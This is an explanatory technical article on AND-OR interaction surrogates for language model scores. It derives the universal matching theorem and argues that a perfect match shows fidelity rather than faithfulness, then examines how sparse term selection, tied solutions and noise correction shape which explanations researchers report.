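# Checking whether an AND-OR surrogate reproduces a language model's output scores

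## What is an AND-OR surrogate of a language model's score?

A large language model takes a prompt and assigns each token in its vocabulary (a word or piece of a word) a probability of coming next. An AND-OR surrogate is a simple formula meant to approximate the model's score for one possible output on one prompt. It adds up weights, each attached to a group of words in the prompt. An AND weight is included only when every word in its group is present, and an OR weight is included when at least one is. Researchers build these surrogates to explain predictions because a person can read a list of weighted word groups but can't work out the reason for a prediction by reading billions of network parameters. How far to trust the list depends on how closely the totals match the model's scores and on what a match can show.

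### The score

Take a prompt and a token that might follow it, and let p be the probability the model gives that token. The score v is the log-odds of p:

v = log( p / (1 − p) )

with the natural logarithm. The score is 0 at p = 0.5, positive when the token is more likely than not, and negative otherwise. Log-odds suit a formula made of sums. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, and a sum of weights can easily overrun those limits. Log-odds can take any value, and adding a weight w multiplies the odds by e^w wherever the score started. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, score single tokens in this way.

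An output of several tokens needs a rule for combining them. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, add up the log-odds token by token:

v = Σ log( p_t / (1 − p_t) ), for t = 1, …, m

Here m is the number of tokens in the target output, and p_t is the probability of the t-th token given the prompt and the target tokens before it. This sum is a convention and differs from the log-odds of the whole sequence. Two tokens with probability 0.5 each have a summed score of 0, although the pair has probability 0.25 and log-odds of about −1.1. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead use the log-odds of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For ten tokens at 0.9 each, the sum gives about 22 and the geometric-mean method gives about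 2.2. Weights from two papers are therefore comparable only if both define v the same way. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues avoid this issue by analysing only the first token of the response.

### Input variables and masked states

The surrogate describes how v changes when parts of the prompt, called input variables, are missing. These variables must be chosen first, and can be tokens, words, phrases or whole sentences. Wang and colleagues use words because models split text into tokens differently. For example, GPT-2 splits "Elements" into two tokens, while LLaMA-7B keeps it as one. Lou and colleagues pick ten meaningful words at random from each prompt and mask all the tokens of a word together. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies models that name the offence in a criminal case, and uses phrases chosen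 by legal experts, such as "with an axe" and "slightly injured".

A masked state is a copy of the prompt that keeps some variables and replaces the rest with a blank, usually a fixed vector meant to carry no information. With n variables there are 2^n such states, which is 1,024 for ten variables and more than a million for twenty. Scoring each state requires a run of the model, so experiments often stop at about ten variables. T is the set of variables kept, and v(T) is the model's score on that state. The state with nothing masked is the full prompt, which is the input the user cares about.

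Any text outside the chosen variables stays in place. Wang and colleagues, for instance, mask only words in the instruction and keep the system prompt fixed. The surrogate then has no term for the system prompt, even if the score depends heavily on it.

The sentence "I am a green hand means that I am a", from the same paper, gives a small example. The expected next word is "beginner", and the only two variables are "green" and "hand". The scores in the table are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. The last two columns show when an AND term and an OR term on this pair of words would count.

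| Words present | Score v | Probability of "beginner" | AND term on {green, hand} | OR term on {green, hand} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −4 | 1.8% | off | off |
| "green" only | −3.5 | 2.9% | off | on |
| "hand" only | −3 | 4.7% | off | on |
| both | 1 | 73% | on | on |

On its own, "green" raises the score by 0.5, and "hand" raises it by 1. If these effects just added together, the full prompt would score −4 + 0.5 + 1 = −2.5. It scores 1 instead, and the extra 3.5 appears only when both words are present.

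### The surrogate formula

The surrogate's output on the masked state T is

φ(T) = b + Σ A(S) + Σ O(S)

The bias b is the surrogate's score when every variable is masked. Chen and colleagues set it to the model's score for the same masked input, which is −4 in the example. S stands for a set of input variables, and the number of variables in S is the order of the term. The first sum runs over the AND terms whose variables are all present (S ⊆ T), each with weight A(S). The second runs over the OR terms with at least one variable present (S ∩ T ≠ ∅), each with weight O(S). A positive weight raises the output's score, and a negative weight lowers it. A complete surrogate has one AND term and one OR term for every non-empty set of variables, so ten variables give 1,023 of each. A pruned surrogate keeps only the terms with large weights.

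Four numbers reproduce the table without any OR terms: b = −4, A({green}) = 0.5, A({hand}) = 1 and A({green, hand}) = 3.5. When only "hand" is present, the total is −4 + 1 = −3. When both words are present, all four numbers count, and the total is −4 + 0.5 + 1 + 3.5 = 1. A general formula derives such weights from the model's scores. The full phrase raises the score by 5, from −4 to 1. Of that increase, 3.5 remains after subtracting each word's separate effect, and this remainder multiplies the odds of "beginner" by about 33.

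Terms from real models look similar. On a physics prompt, Zhang and colleagues report an AND term on "laws", "of" and "motion" that adds 0.41 to the score of "acceleration", which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) illustrates an OR term with a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing". Either word is enough to make the review negative, so the term's weight disappears only when both are masked. OR terms thus capture redundancy between words. They can also be negative, like the one Lou and colleagues found on "fly" and "airspace", which subtracts 0.53 from the score of "rules". For a single variable, AND and OR terms are identical, since "all of them" and "at least one of them" mean the same thing.

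A reader who goes to these papers will mostly find the surrogate under the name "logical model" and its terms under the name "interactions".

### Where the method comes from

The idea of replacing a neural network with something readable goes back at least to the late 1980s, when researchers began extracting if-then rules from trained networks. A well-known example from the mid-1990s is TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik measured both the accuracy of each tree and its fidelity, which is the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network gave the same classification. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% across four data sets.

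TREPAN's tree has to cover every input the network might receive. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) instead introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. For a text, LIME deletes words at random, runs the classifier on each altered copy, and fits a linear formula in which each word is either present or absent. Copies closer to the original have more influence on the fit, and a cap on the number of words keeps the formula short. The AND-OR surrogate follows LIME in covering a single input, switching its words on and off, and summing weights. LIME's linear formulas have no terms for words acting together, so none of them fits the "green hand" table. Even the best one, with all four states counted equally, misses every score by 0.875.

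The joint terms come from the theory of cooperative games, which studies how players should divide what they earn together. The papers on surrogates trace what is now called the Harsanyi dividend to the economist John Harsanyi's *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963). A group's dividend is the part of its earnings that the smaller groups within it do not account for. If the players are words and the earnings are the model's score, the dividend of {green, hand} is the 3.5 above.

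Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University applied the dividend to neural networks. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) used it to write a network's output on one input as a sum of AND terms. The weights of these terms apply only to that input. For example, a group of pixels may have a large weight in a picture where they form a cat's head and almost none in a picture of a bus. Li and Zhang added OR terms two years later to get shorter explanations, and the group has since applied the combined form to language models.

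### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

A surrogate can be good in three senses, which papers on explanation often conflate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions. Fidelity is how well an explanation that is itself a model reproduces the original model's decisions. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the original model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

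In the "green hand" case, fidelity means that the surrogate returns −4, −3.5, −3 and 1, or numbers near them, on the four masked states. Anyone with access to the model's scores can check this. The surrogate is also highly plausible, because "green hand" is an idiom for a novice and a term joining the two words makes sense. That term would seem just as plausible if its weight were 0.35, or if the surrogate's outputs were far from the model's scores. Faithfulness concerns what happens inside the network between prompt and score, and neither matching the four scores nor being plausible is enough to show it.

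Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse the last two. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that case, an explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the worst outcome. They would exclude human judgement entirely from tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

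A surrogate can match a model's scores (fidelity) without reflecting how the model computes them (faithfulness). According to Jacovi and Goldberg, work that infers faithfulness from fidelity assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It is hard to dispute that the same process gives the same predictions, so if the surrogate and the model disagree on some input, that counts against faithfulness. The converse is a much stronger claim, and it fails even in simple arithmetic. A pupil who has memorized that 7 × 8 is 56 and a pupil who adds up eight sevens get the same answer by different processes. Similarly, a language model passes its input through many layers of computation, while the surrogate looks up weights and adds them. Ren and colleagues themselves remark that their finding seems to conflict with the layer-by-layer way a network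 works.

Researchers in this area often write "faithful" when they have measured fidelity, which obscures the gap between the two. This usage predates AND-OR surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation locally faithful if it corresponds to how the classifier behaves near the input in question, and they score its unfaithfulness as a weighted squared error. Ren and colleagues define "unfaith" as the sum of squared differences between the surrogate's and the network's outputs over all masked states. Li and Zhang call AND weights faithful if and only if they reconstruct the network's output on every masked state. These definitions are usable as long as the reader remembers that they are numerical.

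Some researchers conclude more than the definitions support. Ren and colleagues infer from an exact match on masked inputs that the surrogate encodes the same logic as the network. Lou and colleagues treat a close match by a few terms as proof that those terms are the model's basic patterns of inference. Chen and colleagues, in their study of legal models, claim only that the match "partially guarantees" such an interpretation.

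Elsewhere in the field, "faithfulness" has the stronger meaning that an explanation reflects the model's actual decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that develops tests of faithfulness for several kinds of explanation, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next.

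## Why does the complete surrogate match every score, and what does that prove?

A complete surrogate, which keeps a term for every possible set of words, returns exactly the model's score on all 2^n masked states. Researchers call this the universal matching theorem. Ren, Li and colleagues proved it for AND terms, and *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) gives the version with AND and OR terms together. Papers on the method routinely repeat it, among them *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026), which builds surrogates for models such as Qwen-2.5-7B. The proof takes only a few lines and holds for any table of numbers, so a perfect match is much weaker evidence about a language model than it looks.

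### The weight formulas

The AND weight of a set S is an alternating sum of the scores on its subsets:

A(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L), over all L ⊆ S

Here |S| is the number of words in S, and L runs through every subset of S, including the empty set and S itself. The score on S counts positively, the scores on sets one word smaller count negatively, the next size down counts positively again, and so on. For three words a, b and c, this gives

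A({a, b, c}) = v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(none)

The signs alternate because the pairs overlap. Subtracting all three pairs removes each single word's effect twice, so the formula adds it back once.

In the "green hand" example, the scores are −4 with neither word, −3.5 with "green", −3 with "hand" and 1 with both. The formula gives

- A({green}) = −3.5 − (−4) = 0.5
- A({hand}) = −3 − (−4) = 1
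- A({green, hand}) = 1 − (−3.5) − (−3) + (−4) = 3.5

These are the weights that reproduced the table earlier, together with the bias of −4.

The OR weight is the same sum with kept and masked words exchanged, and a minus sign in front:

O(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(N∖L), over all L ⊆ S

N is the set of all the input variables, so v(N∖L) is the score when exactly the words in L are masked. An AND weight therefore measures the effect of adding words to the empty prompt, and an OR weight measures the effect of masking words in the full one. If we used only OR terms to explain the "green hand" scores, O({green}) would be 1 − (−3) = 4, the drop in score when only "green" is masked. O({hand}) would be 4.5. Masking both words lowers the score by 5, which is less than 4 + 4.5 = 8.5, so the OR weight on the pair is 5 − 8.5 = −3.5.

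A surrogate with both AND and OR terms is built by dividing each score into two parts, v(T) = v_and(T) + v_or(T), and applying the AND formula to the first part and the OR formula to the second. By the theorem, the surrogate matches every score however the scores are divided, so choosing among the many exact descriptions requires a criterion other than the match.

### Proof for AND terms

Pick any masked state T. The surrogate's output is the bias plus the weights of all the AND terms whose words are present in T. For the empty set, the formula gives A(∅) = v(∅), which is the bias, so the whole output is a sum over the subsets of T:

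Σ A(S) = Σ Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L), over all S ⊆ T and all L ⊆ S

The first step is to swap the order of the two sums. Instead of going through the weights and listing the scores inside each, go through the scores and collect what multiplies each one. The score v(L) occurs in the weight of every set S that contains L and lies within T. Its total coefficient is therefore

c(L) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|), over all S with L ⊆ S ⊆ T

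The second step is to count those sets. Suppose T has d more words than L. Each S consists of L plus some number m of the d extra words. There are C(d, m) ways to choose them, and each choice carries the sign (−1)^m. By the binomial theorem,

c(L) = Σ C(d, m) (−1)^m = (1 − 1)^d, for m = 0, …, d

This is zero whenever d is at least 1. With two extra words the terms are 1 − 2 + 1, and with three they are 1 − 3 + 3 − 1. Only v(T), the score with d = 0, remains. Its coefficient is 1, so the surrogate's output on T is v(T).

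The "green hand" example with both words present illustrates the cancellation. Each row below shows how one weight depends on the four scores.

| | v(neither) | v(green) | v(hand) | v(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias b | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A({green}) | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| A({hand}) | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| A({green, hand}) | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The values −4, −3.5, −3 and 1 appear nowhere in this table. The bottom row would be the same for any four numbers.

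### Proof for OR terms

Zhang and colleagues prove the OR case by sorting the subsets into four groups and working out the coefficients in each. A shorter proof uses an observation by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, that an OR term becomes a kind of AND term if we swap "present" and "masked". "At least one of these words is present" is true exactly when "all of these words are masked" is false, and the second condition is an AND.

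Take a surrogate with OR terms only, and label each state by the words it masks. Let u(M) be the score when exactly the words in M are masked, so u(M) = v(N∖M). This is the same list of 2^n numbers under new labels, and the AND result applies to it:

u(M) = Σ B(S), over all S ⊆ M

where B(S) is the alternating sum computed from u. For the empty set, B(∅) is the score on the full prompt, v(N). For every other set, comparing the two formulas shows that B(S) = −O(S). Returning to the original labels gives

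v(T) = v(N) − Σ O(S), over non-empty S with no word in T

In other words, start from the full prompt's score and take away each OR weight once all of its words are gone. When everything is masked, every OR weight goes:

v(∅) = v(N) − Σ O(S), over all non-empty S

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves only the sets that share at least one word with T:

v(T) = v(∅) + Σ O(S), over all S with S ∩ T ≠ ∅

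This is the OR surrogate with the all-masked score as its bias. The numbers above confirm it. With only "green" present, the OR terms for {green} and for the pair are both active, so the surrogate's output is −4 + 4 − 3.5 = −3.5.

In the combined surrogate, the AND terms sum to v_and(T) − v_and(∅) and the OR terms sum to v_or(T) − v_or(∅). Together they equal v(T) − v(∅), and the bias adds back v(∅). Zhang and colleagues assign all of v(∅), the all-masked score, to the AND part, which simplifies the algebra without affecting the result.

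### The match holds for any table of numbers

Neither proof depends on where the scores came from. We can replace the four scores in the example with the first four digits of π, so that the states "neither", "green", "hand" and "both" score 3, 1, 4 and 1. The bias is then 3, and the AND weights are −2 for "green", 1 for "hand" and −1 for the pair. With both words present, the surrogate returns 3 − 2 + 1 − 1 = 1, the correct score, and it matches the other three scores too. It also has a term for "green hand" that a reader could try to interpret, although no language model produced the scores.

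Ren, Zhang and colleagues make the same point more formally in a lemma. It concerns a grid with a row for each masked state and a column for each AND term, with a 1 wherever the term is on. They show that this grid is the same for every network and input. Everything specific to the model comes from the list of scores, which the formula turns into a list of weights of the same length.

With AND terms alone, the scores also determine a single bias and set of weights. The all-masked score fixes the bias, each one-word score then fixes one weight, each two-word score fixes the next, and so on up to the full prompt. Li and Zhang state this uniqueness for AND terms alone and for OR terms alone, and count it in favour of the method's faithfulness. Uniqueness does rule out rival formulas for the weights. But the weights only re-express the scores, so we learn nothing more about the model from the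 conversion, just as we learn nothing more about the weather by converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

The match also holds for any choice of blank, the vector that stands in for a masked word. Changing the blank changes the model's scores and therefore the weights, and the surrogate matches the new scores exactly. Ren, Li and colleagues adjust the blank to get a shorter list of large weights, and they call this the safest way to shorten the list because the error stays at zero throughout. But because the match is always perfect, a researcher cannot use it to detect a badly chosen blank.

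Untrained networks are a more realistic test than digits of π. Ren, Zhang and colleagues computed AND and OR terms for several image, text and point-cloud networks from before training until after it, a process that *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN* (2024) first examined. Before training, when the parameters were random, terms of medium order dominated, which the researchers regard as random patterns unrelated to the task. Early training removed most of these terms and strengthened terms on a few variables, and later training added larger terms again. By the theorem, a complete surrogate would have matched the network perfectly at every stage, including before training.

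The complete surrogate also matches noisy scores exactly, because it turns the noise into terms. Suppose each score contains an independent random error with variance σ². Ren, Zhang and colleagues show that the AND weight of a set S then contains an error with variance 2^|S| σ², because the formula adds or subtracts 2^|S| scores. For a ten-word term, the standard deviation of this error is 32 times that of the error in a single score. If the scores are off by about 0.1, the term's weight is off by about 3.2, nearly as much as the whole "green hand" effect.

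This also suggests why medium orders dominate in an untrained network. Ten words have more sets of five than of any other size, 252 of them, and the typical noise in a weight grows with the size of its set. If the scores were independent noise, the total strength of the AND terms would peak at order six. A random network's scores are not quite independent, but they are close enough to make a long list of mid-sized terms suspicious. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) reports an exception. The language model BERT-Medium had mainly very low-order terms at the start of the experiment, probably because it had already been trained on a large body of text. The surrogate matches trained and untrained networks equally well, so the difference between them here is in the pattern of the surrogate's weights.

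Checking for a perfect match is still useful as a test of the software. If a complete surrogate misses a score by more than rounding error, the code may have a wrong sign or have swapped two masked states, or the model may have returned different scores on different runs. Zhang and colleagues follow their proof with plots of surrogate and model outputs on several language models, and present the close agreement as empirical support for the theorem, which doesn't need it because it is already proved. Such plots are informative about the model only when the surrogate is missing some of its terms, because the two curves could then differ.

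### More weights than scores

Counting the weights leads to the same conclusion. With ten input variables, the complete surrogate has 2,047 adjustable numbers, including the bias, to match 1,024 scores. The bias and the AND weights would be enough on their own. A formula with at least one suitable adjustable number per data point can always fit the data, just as a straight line can always pass through two points. The surplus means infinitely many sets of weights fit these scores perfectly.

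A complete surrogate is therefore longer than the table it explains. Building it also requires running the model on all 1,024 masked prompts, since the weight of the ten-word AND term depends on every score. Because every score the surrogate returns was used to build it, it does not "predict" the model's outputs on masked prompts in the ordinary sense of the word, though researchers often describe it that way. The theorem does not cover any prompt outside the 2^n masked copies.

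A close match is evidence about the model when the surrogate has far fewer weights than there are scores. Suppose someone picks 50 terms in advance and fits their weights to 1,024 independent random scores. On average, the fit would account for about 5% of the variation. Picking the best 50 terms after seeing the scores would raise that figure but still leave most of the variation unexplained. So if 50 terms come close to a language model's scores on all 1,024 states, the model's behaviour must have some structure that random numbers lack.

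### What the researchers claim

A perfect match is certain whether the model works by detecting these word groups or in some entirely different way, so seeing one shouldn't change a reader's opinion about how the model works. The strongest readings of the theorem therefore claim more than the algebra proves. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe it as a rigorous foundation for treating the terms as the inference patterns that make up a model's internal logic.

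Chen and colleagues' phrase "partially guarantees" has a reasonable basis. The weights come from the model's real responses to masking, so they describe its behaviour. The weight of 3.5 on "green hand" is a real joint effect of the two words, however the network produces it. The theorem adds that any joint effect the words have on the masked states must show up in some weight.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that the network as a whole must "equivalently encode" an AND relationship wherever an AND weight is non-zero, even though no single neuron computes it. This is a fair statement about inputs and outputs, but the weight also depends on the blank and on how the scores were divided between AND and OR. In the same paper, they acknowledge that, for surrogate models in general, a good match of outputs "cannot fully guarantee" that the two models use the same inference patterns.

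They respond by combining matching with three other properties. Sparsity means that only a few terms have large weights, transfer means that the same terms turn up in other inputs, and discrimination means that a term consistently pushes towards the same category. Matching is the only one of the four that every function has automatically, so any evidence about the model has to come from the other three.

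Sparsity depends on assumptions that a model might violate. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (2023) proves it under three conditions. The network must have no joint effects above a certain order, its confidence must rise as less of the input is masked, and that confidence must not collapse when some of the input is missing. A table of random numbers would normally fail the first condition. Researchers can also test sparsity directly, as in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which compares language models' scores with those of surrogates that keep only the top 3% or 5% of terms.

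Li and Zhang (2023), members of the group that developed the method, warn in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* that the weights might be "just a mathematical transformation" chosen so that the sum matches the model's score. They reason that, if so, terms found in one input would probably not reappear in another, and they set out to check whether they do.

Li and Zhang trained small five-layer networks to classify locations from wireless signal strength, and gave random labels to a varying share of the training examples. A network has to memorize wrongly labelled examples one by one, which makes it less likely to learn patterns that many examples share. As the share of random labels grew, the terms became less transferable from one input to another and pushed less consistently towards one category. Li and Zhang point out that the network's output still equals the sum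 of its terms even in such cases, so the match alone could not have distinguished a network trained on clean labels from one trained on scrambled labels.

The terms did transfer in most of Li and Zhang's other experiments, which used networks for tables, images and three-dimensional shapes. But they conclude that it is "still hard to say" that such terms are an essential explanation of a network.

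## How are the terms of the simplified surrogate chosen?

Infinitely many sets of AND and OR weights reproduce a model's scores exactly, so an exact match doesn't determine which terms the simplified surrogate contains. Researchers look for the set among these whose weights have the smallest total size, then delete the small weights. The result depends on several decisions by the analyst, and sometimes more than one set has the smallest total.

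### The extraction procedure

*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* walks through the procedure on the sentence "A stitch in time saves nine". Later papers follow much the same steps:

1. Choose the input variables. The example sentence has six, and experiments usually take eight to ten.
2. Run the model on every masked state and record the scores. Six variables give 64 states.
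3. Split each score into an AND part, v_and(T) = 0.5v(T) + γ(T), and an OR part, v_or(T) = 0.5v(T) − γ(T). There is one adjustable number γ(T) for each masked state. It cancels when the two parts are added, so any value is allowed.
4. Calculate every AND weight from the AND parts and every OR weight from the OR parts.
5. Adjust the γ values to make the penalty Σ|A(S)| + Σ|O(S)| as small as possible, repeating step 4 after each adjustment until the penalty stops falling.
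6. Keep the terms whose weights exceed a threshold in absolute size, or keep the k largest.

Only step 2 uses the language model. The other steps are arithmetic on the table of scores. Zhang and colleagues report that the whole calculation takes 30 to 50 seconds per prompt on average.

The "green hand" scores of −4, −3.5, −3 and 1 show what γ does. The table gives the weights for three possible splits. The bias is −4 in all three and does not count toward the penalty.

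| Split | A(green) | A(hand) | A(both) | O(green) | O(hand) | O(both) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even (γ = 0) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 | −1.75 | 8.5 |
| All AND (γ = 0.5v) | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All OR (γ = −0.5v) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4.5 | −3.5 | 12 |

All three rows reproduce the four scores. Li and Zhang start the search from the even split, which here has six terms and a penalty of 8.5. No split has a penalty below 5.

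### Why the penalty favours few terms

On the full prompt every term is switched on, so the weights must add up to the difference between the full score and the all-masked score. In the example this is 1 − (−4) = 5. The penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it is at least 5, and it is exactly 5 only if no weight is negative. Each negative weight adds twice its size to the penalty, once for itself and once for the extra positive weight needed to offset it. The even split has one negative weight, −1.75, so its penalty is 5 + 2 × 1.75 = 8.5.

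The penalty therefore discourages weights that cancel each other. This shortens the list because cancellation often comes from describing an effect with the wrong kind of term. Suppose that in the review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", either word alone lowers the score by 3 and both together also lower it by 3. With AND terms alone, each word needs a weight of −3 and the pair needs +3 to undo the double counting, so the three terms have a total penalty of 9. A single OR term with a weight of −3 gives the same scores with a penalty of 3.

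Li and Zhang call this a Lasso loss, after a statistical method that penalises absolute values to push many coefficients to zero. Penalising squared weights would work less well because it does little to remove small weights. Shrinking a weight from 0.1 to 0 lowers a sum of absolute values by 0.1 but a sum of squares by only 0.01. Counting the non-zero weights would measure length most directly, but minimising that count is a much harder search problem.

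With ten variables, there is always an optimal solution in which at least half of the 2,046 weights are exactly zero. This is true for any table of scores, even a random one, and such a solution can still have 1,023 terms, as many as a surrogate with only AND terms.

*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* justifies the penalty with Occam's razor, saying that people usually consider the simplest explanation the most faithful. This is a good reason to show readers the short list first, but a weaker reason to believe that the list describes how the network works, because training does not require a network to compute its scores in the way that is shortest to write down.

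### Two equally good descriptions of the same scores

The running example has a second description with the same penalty. It has an OR term of 0.5 on both words, an AND term of 0.5 on "hand", and an AND term of 4 on both words.

| Words present | Score | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| "green" only | −3.5 | −4 + 0.5 | −4 + 0.5 |
| "hand" only | −3 | −4 + 1 | −4 + 0.5 + 0.5 |
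| both | 1 | −4 + 0.5 + 1 + 3.5 | −4 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 4 |

Each description has three terms, and the absolute weights add up to 5 in both. Minimising the penalty can't tell us which to report.

The tie comes from a simple identity. Let x be 1 if "green" is present and 0 if it is masked, and let y be the same for "hand". Then x AND y is the product xy, and

x OR y = x + y − xy

With neither word present, both sides are 0. With one word present, both are 1. With both present, x + y counts the pair twice, and subtracting xy brings the total back to 1. So we can add an OR term of any weight w on the pair without changing the outputs, as long as we subtract w from each one-word term and add w to the AND term on the pair. The general description is

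O(both) = w, A(green) = 0.5 − w, A(hand) = 1 − w, A(both) = 3.5 + w

The first description has w = 0 and the second has w = 0.5. Every value in between keeps all the weights positive, so the penalty stays at 5. At w = 0.25 there are four terms instead of three, so a minimal penalty doesn't even guarantee the shortest list of terms.

In the first description, "green" makes a small contribution of its own. In the second, it has no term of its own, and the two words are partly redundant because either one is enough to add 0.5. The scores don't support one interpretation over the other. The large AND term on the pair is safer to interpret, because its weight is between 3.5 and 4 in every description with the minimum penalty.

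*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* uses the same identity in a made-up logical function of five variables. The paper rewrites one part of the function, "x₄ or x₅", as x₄ + x₅ − (x₄ and x₅), which increases the number of terms from four to six. The penalty also rises from 4 to 6, because the longer version contains a negative weight. Penalties tie when the alternatives involve no extra cancellation, as with "green hand".

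### Repeated fits on real models

In the same paper, the researchers tested how much the terms vary between fits. They used two sizes of BERT, an older language model, which they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They fitted the surrogate twice to the same model and sentence, starting from different random values of γ, and compared the 100 largest terms of each kind.

| Model | AND terms in both fits | OR terms in both fits |
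|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

These figures are very low. With ten variables there are 1,023 possible sets of words, so two random selections of 100 would share about 10% on average. The figure for BERT-base's AND terms is only slightly above that. Many terms in a top 100 are presumably small and change rank easily, but the researchers show an example sentence for which the five largest terms changed with the starting values.

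They attribute the variation to the search settling in different local minima. But the penalty is a sum of absolute values of linear functions of γ, so it is convex and all its local minima have the same value. Therefore, either the two fits reached different minima with equal penalties, as in the "green hand" tie, or at least one stopped before reaching a minimum. Comparing the final penalties helps to tell these cases apart, because if they differ, the fit with the higher penalty had not reached a minimum.

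Starting every search from γ = 0 makes the output repeatable, but it hides a tie without resolving it, because the search returns the same one of several equally good answers every time.

The paper's remedy is to fit surrogates for two or more models together. For each set of words, the main part of the new penalty counts only the largest weight among the models, so a term already used for one model adds little to the penalty when it is used for the others. On an example sentence, the two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 largest terms, up from 16 with separate fits. Joint fitting gives a principled way to break ties, but the terms chosen for one model now depend on which other models the analyst fits with it. The agreement is also partly a product of the method, which favors shared terms and limits how far the models' γ values can differ, so it shouldn't be counted as independent evidence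 that the models work alike.

### The noise-removal step

Li and Zhang add an optional step that shortens the list further by adjusting the scores during the fit. Each score v(T) becomes v(T) + ε(T), and the search adjusts the ε and γ values together to reduce the penalty. They suggest capping each correction at 5% of the gap between the full-prompt score and the all-masked score. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* lowers the cap to 2%, and Zhang and colleagues use 1%.

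The procedure corrects the scores because small errors in them can grow into large errors in the weights of high-order terms. However, it doesn't test whether a correction removes noise, so it removes whatever a small correction can remove, including small effects that are real.

In the "green hand" example the gap is 5, so a 5% cap allows corrections of up to 0.25. One of the cheapest solutions is this:

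| Words present | Original score | Corrected score | Error against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −4 | −3.75 | +0.25 |
| "green" only | −3.5 | −3.75 | −0.25 |
| "hand" only | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Two terms, 0.75 on "hand" and 3.75 on the pair, now reproduce the corrected scores exactly with a bias of −3.75. The penalty has fallen from 5 to 4.5, and the surrogate no longer has a term for "green", although "green" raised the model's score by 0.5. On the full prompt, the surrogate's output corresponds to a 68% probability for "beginner", compared with the model's 73%.

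Comparing this surrogate with the corrected scores will show no error, but the model never produced those scores, so the corrections have to count as error against the original ones. Treating the corrections as part of the surrogate would be worse, since with ten variables they would add 1,024 adjustable numbers, one for every score. Li and Zhang say that the step makes the surrogate shorter but less accurate. For its BERT surrogates, *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* correctly leaves the corrections out and plots the result against the real outputs. With this step, even a surrogate that keeps all its terms is guaranteed to match those outputs only to within the cap, and dropping terms adds further error.

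### What the analyst decides

The first step is to choose which words can appear in the explanation. For the film reviews, the researchers skipped words without clear meaning for sentiment, such as pronouns, and drew ten at random if more than ten remained. For next-word prediction, they took roughly the first 30 words of a document, made sure the word to be predicted was meaningful, and again drew ten at random. Another draw from the same passage would give a different list of terms. Filtering is also risky because some standard lists of words to skip include "not", which can reverse the sentiment of a review.

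Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, chose variables only from the question at the end of each prompt. One of their prompts says that Caren works as a teacher and that Emily is her colleague, and then asks for Emily's job. The word "teacher" is in the background, so no term can contain it, even though it reveals the answer. This suited their purpose of comparing the terms with and without the background, but a reader who saw only the terms could easily think that the word had no effect on the model's output.

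When experts choose the phrases, their choice can affect the results. In the study of legal models by Chen and colleagues, two senior lawyers chose ten phrases per case. In one case, Andy bites a man, and Bob then kills the man with a shovel. For the judgment on Andy, the annotators marked four phrases as relevant, two as irrelevant and four, all about Bob, as forbidden. An AND term counted as reliable only if it had at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. Of the 45 possible pairs of phrases, 14 meet that condition. Chen and colleagues report that 41.5% of the effects were reliable for SaulLM-7B-Instruct, a model trained on legal texts. That figure depends on both the model's behaviour and how many phrases about Bob the lawyers put on the list.

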